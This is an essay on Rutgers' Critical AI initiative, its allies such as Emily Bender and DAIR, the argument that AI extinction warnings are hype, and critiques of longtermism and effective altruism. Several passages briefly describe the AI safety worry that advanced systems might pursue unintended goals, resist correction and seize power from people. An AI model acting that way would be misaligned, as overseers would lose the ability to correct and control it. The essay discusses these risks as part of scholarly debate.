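# Critical AI on AI safety, existential risk and longtermism

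## What Critical AI is and who its allies are

Critical AI is an interdisciplinary initiative at Rutgers University in New Jersey. It produces a peer-reviewed journal, also called *Critical AI*, with Duke University Press. The literary scholar Lauren M. E. Goodlad leads both. She and many of the contributors prioritize harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labor exploitation. They treat much of the talk about AI wiping out humanity as AI hype, meaning claims that exaggerate what the technology can do, usually to the benefit of those who sell it.

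The journal's mission statement and author guidelines do not mention human extinction, so its position has to be inferred from what Goodlad and the other editors write under their own names. Contributors' articles and blog posts express only the contributors' views. Allies outside Rutgers, above all the linguist Emily M. Bender and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), share much of the journal's outlook but speak only for themselves.

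### The initiative and the journal

Critical AI started as a working group in the humanities. The Rutgers Center for Cultural Analysis, on its page *Critical AI*, says the group started because few people understand AI well, it is "subject to hype, misinformation, and anxiety", and humanities scholars seldom shape the discussion about making it ethical or democratic. Goodlad, a professor of English and comparative literature, chairs the steering committee. According to Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Steering Committee* page, the other members include philosophers, a law professor, a medical anthropologist, a cell biologist, two computer scientists and an electrical engineer.

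The earliest events listed in Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Archived Events* (2021) took place in February and March 2021. On 12 February, Meredith Whittaker gave a keynote on AI and social control. Whittaker was then co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. In the abstract, Whittaker urged movements for justice to go beyond "corporate-sponsored 'ethics'" and confront concentrated power.

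That autumn Rutgers and the Australian National University (ANU) ran six workshops on the ethics of data curation, with money from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency. The first, on 7 October 2021, was about "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A "stochastic parrot" is the paper's term for a language model that strings words together by probability, without understanding them. Goodlad wrote the blog report on the session.

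A second series, Data Ontologies, followed from February to May 2022. The organizers' program, which the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science published, listed their complaints about ever-larger models, including the carbon emissions, the "mistaken belief" that GPT-3 understands language, and the haste to treat such software as the foundation of all future AI. At the first meeting, Goodlad and the anthropologist Caroline Schuster led a discussion of "Reward is Enough", a paper on whether learning from rewards could produce general intelligence. The group was thus debating general AI, and doubting the claims made for it, some nine months before ChatGPT came out.

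The journal launched in 2023 with "Data Worlds", a double issue that Goodlad edited with Katherine Bode of ANU. Goodlad and the computer scientist Matthew Stone then edited an issue on large language models. According to Duke University Press' *Critical AI* page, the journal publishes two issues a year, with volume 4 in 2026, and accepts short thinkpieces of 2,500 to 3,000 words and articles of up to 8,000. Authors submit anonymized manuscripts, and the editors refuse work that a language model has substantially written. In its guidelines, the journal also describes "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term in a climate of hype, and asks contributors to discuss particular applications in their contexts. This is sensible advice for writing about a hiring tool or a chatbot, but it is harder to apply to arguments about existential risk, which usually concern a general system that nobody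 has built yet.

Critical AI @ Rutgers uses its blog as a looser outlet for research, reviews, commentary, student posts, event recordings and previews of journal articles. The initiative also runs Design Justice Labs, a web platform with peer-reviewed teaching materials, and held an institute at the University of Pretoria in July 2024. The *Lauren Goodlad* biography from the University of California Humanities Research Institute lists support from the National Science Foundation and the Mellon Foundation. It also lists a National Endowment for the Humanities grant that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, canceled in April 2025.

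Critical AI @ Rutgers' guide for instructors, *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2023), is probably the most practical thing the initiative has produced. Goodlad and Sharon Stoerger drafted the core in 2023 with Rutgers advisory bodies. Many co-authors have since revised it, and the initiative was working on another update for fall 2026. The guide is meant to prepare teachers for discussions with students and colleagues, and it ranges from an explanation of generative AI to advice on changing assignments.

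One of the guide's first exercises asks students to describe an AI from a film, novel or game, explain how it works, and compare it with a real chatbot. Much of the document contrasts fictional "AI" with "actually existing harms". These harms include bias, unlicensed use of copyrighted work, surveillance, energy use and badly paid data labor, and the 2025 edition adds chatbots that encourage delusion or suicide. The guide calls language models "misaligned" because they cannot guarantee true answers or trace where an answer came from, while AI safety researchers mostly use the word for systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

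### What "critical" means

The initiative is part of the wider academic field of critical AI studies, which examines AI with the methods of the humanities and social sciences. The field's usual definition comes from *Critical AI* (Raley and Rhee, 2023), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *American Literature*. The special issue has the same title and publisher as the Rutgers journal but is a separate project, although Raley is on the Rutgers journal's advisory board.

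Raley and Rhee accept that "AI" is a reductive, even absurd term, but keep it for convenience. They use it to mean "an assemblage of technological arrangements and sociotechnical practices", and also a concept, an ideology and a *dispositif*, Michel Foucault's word for the web of institutions, rules and knowledge through which power works. For them, being critical means working across disciplines and close to the technology. The critic needs technical literacy (how the code and models run), sociocultural literacy (how AI relates to capital and to a new managerial class) and historical literacy (where neural networks, cybernetics and statistics came from).

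Their opening example is *Myriad (Tulips)*, a 2018 installation by the artist Anna Ridler. Ridler photographed thousands of tulips over three months, labeled each picture by hand, and used the pictures to train a program that generates fake tulips. The wall of photographs shows visitors the human labor that a finished AI product normally hides. Much work in the field tries to do something similar in writing.

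They close with five lines of inquiry: the history of AI, the category of the human, knowledge and classification, rhetoric and aesthetics, and the interpretation of machine decisions. None of these involves forecasting what AI will become, and they warn against thinking of AI only in terms of the present and "an irrationally exuberant future". So a scholar trained in this field will probably ask who is telling a story of catastrophe, and why, before asking how likely the catastrophe is.

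Goodlad's own emphasis is economic. *Critical AI Literacy* (Goodlad, 2023), a set of slides for a July webinar, told the audience not to panic and described AI as "a political economy that concentrates power". Goodlad's *Humanities in the Loop* also compares the promotion of chatbots to a new manifest destiny that rests on surveillance and the privatization of the online commons.

Critical AI has internal critics. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, object to reading too much into single outputs, relying on theories made for older kinds of computing, and assuming a simple chain of cause and effect between an algorithm and a harm. The first objection matters most for the dispute over risk, because a few foolish answers from a chatbot are weak evidence about what the underlying system can do. Leonard (2024), in *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*,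 observes that scholars in the field stake their credibility on the thesis that AI is less revolutionary than its promoters claim, yet depend on public excitement about AI for readers and grants. Leonard proposes writing about particular technologies, such as "transformer-based language models", instead of "AI" at large.

### The two camps

Critical AI has joined a dispute that is usually described as one between AI safety and AI ethics. Both groups study how AI affects society, and they differ mostly in emphasis.

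AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. The central worry is a system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work and pursues goals its makers never intended. Such a system might resist correction and gain power over the people it was supposed to serve. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

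AI ethics researchers prioritize present harms: discrimination, labor exploitation, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. They tend to look for the cause in companies and institutions, while safety researchers often look at the system's goals and behavior. The two groups argued more loudly after an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the chief one. Both bear on AI risk because, if the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, even a small cut in the chance of extinction may seem to outweigh a large present benefit. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) names these as the philosophies that people who predict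 an AI catastrophe most often appeal to.

Many people hold positions between the camps. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch works on current harms, and its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes effective altruism and longtermism for weaknesses in dealing with social and political questions. The group still takes long-term risks seriously, and objects only to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the flexible abilities of a human, the sole focus of policy. Critical AI has also been open to the other side. According to Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Events* (2021) page, which the initiative has kept up to date, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus lectured in November 2022 on what a sound basis for AGI would look like. In February 2023 Sam Bowman, then a visiting researcher at the AI company Anthropic, joined a roundtable, though it was about the future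 of human writing rather than existential risk.

### Bender and the benchmark paper

The ties to the ethics camp are much closer. On the evening of 24 March 2022, for example, Bender spoke at the third Data Ontologies workshop about *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper she wrote with Raji and three others. Two of the five authors, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, worked at Google Research when they wrote it.

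Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a set of test data together with a metric, whose score researchers take as a measure of some task or ability. A few benchmarks have become so prestigious that a record score on them counts as progress toward flexible, general AI. Raji and colleagues argue that this inference fails because whoever builds a dataset collects the data for a purpose, chooses the categories and leaves things out, so no finite dataset can represent ability in general. A benchmark used to measure general ability therefore lacks what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what its users claim.

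The title comes from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow arbitrary categories, and it "includes" whatever is missing only through a door to the outside. The paper also cites computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that programs classify irises and mushrooms with ever greater accuracy but have had no effect on botany or mycology. Researchers had worked on those problems because the data were at hand. In the talk, Bender attacked the wider habit of chasing record scores and called for slower work, with tests for specific tasks judged by experts in the relevant discipline.

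The literary scholar Meredith Martin, who directs Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, wrote the response for the Critical AI blog. *AI off the Rails* (Martin, 2022) turns the argument against AGI itself, calling the "lie of 'generality'" a central problem in the pursuit of AGI and the hype around it. Martin also reports that humanities scholars disagreed. At an earlier Princeton event, Ted Underwood was excited about interpreting machine-made texts and images, Lauren Klein was far more wary, and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, was taken aback by Underwood's optimism. Martin ends the post by asking how those outside machine learning can "unify behind Bender and Gebru and other critics of AI", and thanks Goodlad, among others, for discussion and edits.

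The post is still right that a high score on a narrow test does not prove general intelligence. But a flawed test is not evidence that machines lack intelligence, and the post's doubts about what they can do have dated badly. Martin gave writing a poem as an example of something a machine that was good at chess was especially unlikely to do. By the end of that year, ChatGPT was publicly available and could write a sonnet on request. The initiative returned to measurement in May 2025, when Goodlad, Stone and the anthropologist Webb Keane held a panel on how anthropology and comparative literature might help benchmark machine intelligence.

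### How close the ties are

Bender is connected with Critical AI formally as well as intellectually, and is listed on the journal's masthead as associate editor for computational linguistics. The teaching guide also credits Bender with advice on an early draft. Other associate editors include Deborah Raji (first author of the benchmark paper), Whittaker and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The international advisory board includes Mitchell, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, all known for research on bias and other present harms.

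The link with DAIR is thinner. Gebru founded the institute in 2021 after leaving Google in the controversy over "Stochastic Parrots", and Leonard names the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations among its first funders. The journal's masthead lists nobody with a DAIR affiliation, and it includes neither Gebru nor Hanna, who left Google to join the institute. Milagros Miceli, an adviser to the journal, comes closest to being a shared member. Leonard counts a 2022 paper that Miceli co-wrote among the research DAIR has funded, but the masthead gives Miceli a different affiliation. The rest of the connection is through Bender, who writes with both Gebru and Hanna.

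The projects also work to different standards. Articles in *Critical AI* are peer reviewed and have to make sense to readers in other disciplines. DAIR is a research institute that openly opposes the big technology companies, and its researchers publish mainly in technical conferences and journals run by others. It also produces a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which does not claim to be neutral. Its hosts, Bender and Hanna, promise listeners "catharsis" and say they find the worst AI hype and pop it with sharp needles. In 2022 they gave three episodes to a single blog post by a Google vice president. The show can be funny and well informed, but it is not peer reviewed, and Bender's role as an editor of *Critical AI* does not make her remarks on the show the journal's views. The same caution applies to DAIR's best-known contribution to the quarrel over longtermism, the paper in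 which Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which came out in 2024 in *First Monday*, an internet studies journal with no connection to Rutgers.

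## How the argument that AI doom is hype works

"AI doom" is the critics' label for predictions that AI will destroy humanity. The argument that such predictions are hype has four steps:

1. "AI" is a marketing term for statistical systems, which their promoters wrongly describe as minds.
2. People who predict doom and people who predict utopia both assume that machines will gain almost unlimited power.
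3. That assumption brings AI companies investment, prestige and influence over regulation.
4. Meanwhile, lawmakers and the public pay less attention to the harm that AI already does.

Goodlad and the other editors of *Critical AI* argue mainly for the first step. When they write about exaggeration and profit, they usually discuss promises that AI will transform work or education, and seldom mention extinction. Their allies, above all Bender and Hanna, combine the four steps and apply them to AI doom.

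### "AI" as a marketing term

Goodlad's most recent account of language models is in *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, an August 2026 interview from University of California Press. Goodlad describes "AI" as the label under which big technology companies market enormous statistical models, built mostly from data they took without consent. Goodlad borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a signifier (the spoken or written form of a word) and a signified (the concept it stands for). Language models train on signifiers alone, so on this view they do not understand language as a reader does. They also lack what Goodlad, following Jacques Derrida, calls *vouloir-dire*, the desire to say something.

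In its teaching guide, which draws on an article by Stone, Goodlad and Natalie Sammons, Critical AI @ Rutgers explains that engineers developed the architecture behind ChatGPT to score how probable a sequence of words is, which helped with machine transcription and translation. Earlier engineers knew that "reasoning" and "learning" were loose names for computational substitutes, though they did not always say so. The initiative argues that companies now blur the difference by selling chatbots that call themselves "I", while large numbers of badly paid workers label data and correct the output.

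In February 2023, Goodlad and Sam Baker had made a similar case for general readers in Public Books' *Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"*. A toddler can tell a kangaroo from an elephant after a few examples, and knows that a kangaroo printed on a cup is not an animal. A machine learning model needs thousands of pictures and a great deal of computing power to do anything comparable. Goodlad and Baker blame the habit of comparing the two on marketing, obscure technology and public ignorance.

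Bender and Hanna write in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* that AI hype is as old as AI research. The computer scientist John McCarthy needed a name that would cover a mixed group of researchers at a 1956 summer workshop and keep out Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of the neighboring field of cybernetics. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term even in the original grant proposal. Today it covers protein prediction, chess programs, translation and chatbots. According to Bender, grouping these separate, purpose-built systems under one name creates the illusion of a single machine that can learn anything. Bender also suggests that when a language model appears to reason, people may be misreading a system that only predicts likely words.

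Much of this is correct. "AI" is a vague term, language models are statistical, and they learn very differently from children. These facts do not imply that language models can only imitate, and recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with Bender's explanation.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in a formal language that software can check step by step, so the check doesn't depend on a reader, who may mistake fluent prose for reasoning. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the next Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

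The 2025 models are also evidence against the claim that every system is purpose-built. Both were versions of general-purpose language models that their makers had trained to reason at length, not programs that could do only mathematics.

Goodlad told University of California Press that "reasoning" models use more computation to compare possible outputs, and that "agentic" AI connects a language model to other programs. Goodlad treats both as the latest turn in the hype and complains that running the models often costs more than employing the workers they are supposed to replace, but accepts that Anthropic's coding tool is changing how developers work. Goodlad's rough description of how these systems operate is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what they can achieve, and statistical models did solve the Olympiad problems.

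The dispute over whether AI systems understand language is less important to existential risk than it seems. A virus understands nothing and can still kill millions of people. The risk of losing control of an AI system depends on whether it can plan, find weaknesses in software, persuade people and keep working toward a goal when conditions change. A lack of understanding would be reassuring if it reliably made systems fail at these tasks. Critics who claim that it does are making a prediction about capability, which they need to test on current systems rather than derive from a theory of language.

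Weak systems can also be dangerous. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf answers the charge that skeptics think AI is harmless because it is fake. He thinks generative AI is very dangerous because it does not work as advertised, and he describes what happens when institutions build it into critical social systems anyway. Goodlad has similar worries about chatbots in schools and health care. These worries would hold even if every claim about superhuman machines were false, but they aren't evidence for or against those claims.

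### Doom, utopia and criti-hype

Goodlad and Baker note in passing that both admirers and fearful critics of AI compare it to human thought, but they do not say that the two groups share a belief in nearly unlimited machine power. Bender and Hanna made that broader charge in a KQED interview about their book *The AI Con*, where they presented AI boosters and "doomers" as two sides of the same coin.

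The idea has spread well beyond their circle. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, lists claims that AI will make humans extinct alongside claims that it will cure cancer or end the need for work. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) analyzes the language of existential risk as AI hype. It examines the increasingly influential argument that machines more intelligent than humans are possible, perhaps inevitable.

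The technology scholar Lee Vinsel had already named the general pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. An early example comes from social media. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, traces the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg offers investors. If Meta tells investors that it can make people buy almost anything, a critic who warns that Meta controls our minds is repeating its sales pitch.

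Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the idea to the March 2023 pause letter, which had by then gathered more than 27,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's. The essay compares the letter's language to the earlier excitement over self-driving cars, when people also talked of intelligent machines taking over. Vinsel is critical of AI alarm too. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Vinsel as saying that two commentators "bloviate free of empirical inquiry".

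Criti-hype is a useful warning to journalists and academics who take a company's claims at face value, but it is less useful for settling who is right. People who hoped for cheap nuclear power and people who feared nuclear war both believed, correctly, that splitting atoms releases enormous energy. A critic has to show that the capability behind a warning is exaggerated before calling it criti-hype. A forecast that depends on machines reasoning through hard problems was much easier to dismiss in 2023 than it is now.

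Also, not all predictions of disaster require a nearly omnipotent machine. Some safety researchers expect systems far beyond human ability, but others worry about many systems of roughly human ability, which could be copied cheaply and given access to important infrastructure. Showing that the first scenario is fanciful would barely weaken the case for the second.

### Who gains from the warnings

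Goodlad mostly links profit to optimism about AI. Goodlad told University of California Press that big companies try to make AI seem to be evolving very quickly, because their "air of inevitability depends on an uninterrupted monologue". Goodlad and Stone titled their 2024 special issue "Beyond Chatbot-K" to mock companies' use of version numbers to suggest endless progress. They expected GPT-5 soon afterwards, and when it came, Goodlad judged the launch among OpenAI's least impressive. Goodlad says that hardly a sentence of the issue needs to be withdrawn.

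The teaching guide quotes the journalist Matteo Wong, who describes a "trillion-dollar tautology" in which AI's power to transform the world supposedly justifies any amount of spending, and its supporters will spend any amount to make it transform the world. Critical AI @ Rutgers adds that schools can give AI companies both customers and legitimacy. In a footnote, the guide calls artificial general intelligence "a poorly defined concept often leveraged for marketing purposes". None of this is specifically about doom, though a company benefits when investors believe it is close to general AI.

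In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a short statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and researchers signed it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*). But Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had said that many people in the field held such fears privately and were now admitting to them.

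Baker could be right about the executives' motives and still be wrong about the risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, and then hears AI companies warn about it. If the companies would be just as likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the reader's estimate should stay at 10%.

Now suppose that companies are twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, and that a more skeptical reader starts with a 5% probability of danger. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 are then dangerous and 950 are safe. If companies warn in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 40% of the safe ones, they warn in 40 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones. The probability of danger given a warning is therefore 40 out of 420, or about 9.5%.

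These numbers are made up, but the rule is general. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence. The warning is evidence *against* the danger only if companies warn more often when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, which is a much stronger claim. Readers who distrust the companies should set their statements aside and look at other evidence, such as experiments and the views of people who have no financial stake in AI.

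The companies' interests are also less simple than the argument suggests. The guide defends SB 1047, a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. It quotes the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who called the bill "modest" and said it was facing "an extraordinary lobbying effort". The governor vetoed it that September. If companies talk about catastrophe to get regulations that suit them, it is surprising that they fight so hard against regulations meant to prevent it. A critic could answer that they do both because signing a statement is easier than obeying a law. That answer is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory then fits both companies that support safety rules and companies that oppose them. The labs' later calls to slow down raise the same difficulty.

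Some people who warn of AI doom do not sell AI. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a May podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, to a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on AI as an existential threat. The episode notes describe Sanders's "descent into doomerism". Sanders has spent decades attacking corporate power, so the profit motive cannot directly explain his warnings. Perhaps the companies have fooled him, but critics would have to prove the companies' story false to show that.

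### Hype in the press

Companies need others to spread their claims. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) traces the promotion of ChatGPT through company websites, blogs and interviews by Silicon Valley figures, and *New York Times* articles, and finds that well-placed promoters and a media frenzy drove the hype together. Nielsen (2024), then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, similarly concluded that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage in general, and that reporters often accept their claims about what AI can do now and will be able to do in the future.

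Critical AI has tried to improve this coverage. Its blog has a feature called the AI Hype Report. There is no firm evidence that it earlier ran an "AI Hype Wall of Shame" with DAIR. In February 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora, the initiative acknowledged on X that the product was impressive and listed five questions for journalists to ask "relentlessly".

Narayanan has done similar work outside the journal with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, includes annotated news stories. One story, about a study that used software to find patterns in medical images, had a cover picture of a robot arm shaking a human hand. The study's real message appeared only at the end of the story, in a quotation from an expert. Another story, from the *Financial Times* in November 2021, was about digital university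 exams. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software for monitoring exams at home suffers from bias and poor validity, enables surveillance, and had provoked protests from students, nonprofits and senators.

This kind of annotation works well when a product already exists, because the annotator can compare the claim with the product. A story about extinction is harder to annotate. The annotator can check who is speaking and what the story says about current models, but then has to engage with a forecast.

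### Attention to present harms

The teaching guide lists telling hype from useful information as one of five critical AI literacies, but it does not discuss extinction. Its clearest claim about distraction is that optimistic promises that future AI will help solve climate change draw attention away from the electricity data centers are using now. The guide's link to doom is an article by Bender and Hanna that its reading list recommends.

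In that 2023 article for Scientific American, Bender and Hanna say the real threat is what AI already does, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Their examples include discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and software that helps employers steal wages. Baker also told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms.

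Narayanan's position is more careful and probably the easiest to defend. In tweets that Techdirt quotes, Narayanan called the pause letter's worries "valid long-term concerns" but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms, including security risks. Narayanan also feared that the letter's exaggerations would lead companies to lock down their models further. One can accept all of this and still think the long-term danger deserves serious work.

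Establishing whether talk of AI doom diverts attention from other harms would require comparing news coverage, research funding or legislation. It is not obvious that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another. The extinction statement gave Baker an occasion to discuss discrimination in a popular magazine, and SB 1047 put people worried about catastrophe on the same side as people worried about corporate power. Even if talk of doom does take attention from other topics, the complaint is fair only if doom deserves less attention. That depends on what the systems can do, which is the subject of the argument's first step.

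### Critics who reject the hype frame

Some of the sharpest objections come from people who share Goodlad's politics. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it cannot do, or will not be able to do soon. Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim, and they think it misses the political uses of AI. One habit they criticize is "declaring AI doomerism advertising." They do not believe in scheming machines either, and they agree that false claims need correcting.

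One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to search social media and cancel foreign students' visas. The software will certainly flag the wrong people, but making it more accurate would not fix the problem. If the aim is to deport more people and frighten the rest into silence, the errors help, since nobody can be sure of being safe.

Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. They agree with Bender and Hanna that predictions of automation are advertising, but add that workers hear the same predictions as a threat. A tool can push down pay without matching the quality of a worker's output if it is cheap and good enough, as IKEA furniture and fast fashion were when they took over much of their markets.

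Goodlad made a similar point years earlier in *To the Editor*, a letter to the literary journal *PMLA* from the days of GPT-3. Goodlad wrote that if chatbots ever replaced schools, it would be because "democracy failed", not because technology had made educated people superfluous.

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is harmful mainly because it entrenches AI by concentrating power and resources in the industry, speeding AI's spread through other sectors, and leaving the public with little say. They consider its inaccuracy a lesser problem, so they don't see the usual remedy of teaching people to recognize inaccuracy as the main solution. They recommend "contestation", which means undermining the promoters' legitimacy and organizing people to demand a different course.

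This argument is uncomfortable for an initiative whose best-known document is "Teaching Critical AI Literacies". The guide partly concedes the point, saying that no teacher or student can neutralize harms that come from concentrated economic power. It expresses hope that literacy will turn passive consumers into citizens who can make decisions about technology, which would at least make organizing easier.

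For existential risk, though, shifting the focus from accuracy to power is not enough. Blix and Glimmer can treat performance as secondary because even a bad tool can lower wages or intimidate students. But a system can take control away from people only if it is capable enough, so assessing that risk requires judging what the technology can do.

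## The case against effective altruism, longtermism and the labs' safety claims

Some philosophers argue that an existential catastrophe would be so bad that preventing even a tiny chance of one deserves a great deal of money and effort. If they are right, doubts about what AI can do are a poor reason to ignore the risk. Critics reject this reasoning and distrust the billionaires and AI companies that have adopted it.

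### Critical AI's own record

Critical AI's own statements on the subject are brief. In October 2023 Goodlad argued for preventing "narrowly defined and far-fetched risks from diverting attention from actually existing harms". Goodlad clearly rejects existential-risk framing here, but "far-fetched" is a judgment about probability and needs evidence about AI systems.

Neither the teaching guide nor Goodlad's August 2026 interview mentions effective altruism or longtermism by name. The guide comes closest in a footnote, where Critical AI @ Rutgers describes AGI as "bound up in the history of eugenics" and cites Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper and Goodlad and Stone's introduction to the journal's issue on language models. Goodlad has an independent interest in that history, and told University of California Press that the nineteenth century gave rise to the statistical modeling of human traits,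 including eugenicists' attempts to measure and rank intelligence.

The detailed case comes from allied or sympathetic writers, especially Gebru, Torres and the philosopher Alice Crary. None of the three is on the journal's masthead.

### The longtermist calculation

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about 100 years, the future could hold ten million billion (10¹⁶) lives. Bostrom considers this figure conservative because it leaves out space colonies and digital minds.

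Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected benefit is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The project is therefore worth 100 million lives, although nobody could detect its effect on the risk. This result depends on counting possible people the same way as living ones and on maximizing expected value even when the probabilities are tiny.

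*A case against strong longtermism*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's own forum, extends the method. It starts from an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of longtermism, that $100 given to the best global health charities saves 0.025 lives, or one life per $4,000. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, then $100 spent on existential risk does as much good if it lowers the risk by 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶. By the same standard, it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower the risk by 0.0000000000005%.

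No one can measure changes that small, so funding decisions end up resting on a guess. AlgorithmWatch calls this false precision, and warns that the apparent clarity of such calculations appeals to powerful decision-makers. Longtermists know the problem well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named it "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, an unarmed mugger promises you an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. However little you believe the promise, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people would keep the wallet, and a theory that implies they should give it up is probably flawed.

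This is a serious objection to strong longtermism, but it has much less force against concern about AI, because many people who worry about AI don't think the chance of catastrophe is tiny. If the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, the expected toll among the roughly 8 billion people alive now, without counting future generations, is 80 million deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War.

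If we count only living people, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves 80 expected lives. A project that cut the risk from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000, and at $4,000 per life it would be worth up to $3.2 billion. The case for pursuing minute reductions in risk therefore depends on counting future people, but the case for taking a 1% risk seriously does not. A critic can still deny that the risk is as high as 1%, or that anyone knows how to lower it, but refuting longtermism would not settle either question.

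### Justice and money

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary argues that adding up wellbeing across billions of years requires an abstract "point of view of the universe", from which injustice is invisible. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the totals. Suppose two towns have equally high rates of asthma, but in one of them officials deliberately put the incinerators next to a Black neighborhood. The residents of that town have a claim to redress that depends on this history and can't be seen from the health statistics alone.

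Longtermists also hold that adding a happy person makes the world better. Many people have the opposite intuition, that morality concerns how well lives go rather than how many there are. Crary thinks the question makes no sense in the abstract, so any calculation that assumes an answer is empty. This goes further than the criticism from Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism. Singer doubts that we live at a uniquely decisive moment, and recommends helping people escape poverty and get an education, which would do good whether or not he is right. Crary rejects that program too, because it leaves the economic system that produces poverty unexamined.

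Crary's most concrete example is climate change. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, rank it below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to kill everyone. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees of warming. Ord calls 13 degrees an unprecedented calamity, though not an existential catastrophe. Crary finds this callous, since climate change is already killing and uprooting people, and disproportionately harms racialized and Indigenous groups. Ord also accepts that environmental damage could lead to extinction indirectly, by causing political instability, and Crary argues that it is not clear why an indirect cause should be less urgent.

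Crary argues persuasively that ranking problems by their chance of causing extinction gives bad guidance on climate policy. But concern for justice can also support concern about AI. If a few companies are endangering 8 billion people who never agreed to it, that is an injustice in the ordinary sense, and recognizing it doesn't require adding up people's wellbeing.

In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary doubts that the companies are close to AGI. Crary argues that a system that improved itself would need agency, meaning the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Crary sees no reason to expect this of language models, and calls the belief that AGI is imminent "more religious than scientific" if it rests on the hope that new abilities will emerge. This is a demanding, philosophical standard of agency. By the time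 of the talk, programmers were already handing whole tasks to language models that could plan the work, write the code and test it. A powerful system that could not question its own goals would also be more worrying than one that could.

Crary also criticizes the movement's funding. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of effective altruism's biggest funders, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. In the 2026 talk, Crary adds that cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin gave $650 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk nonprofit that had received $14 million from Elon Musk. Torres had made a similar complaint in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*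 (2021), pointing to the large sums that Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave to Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

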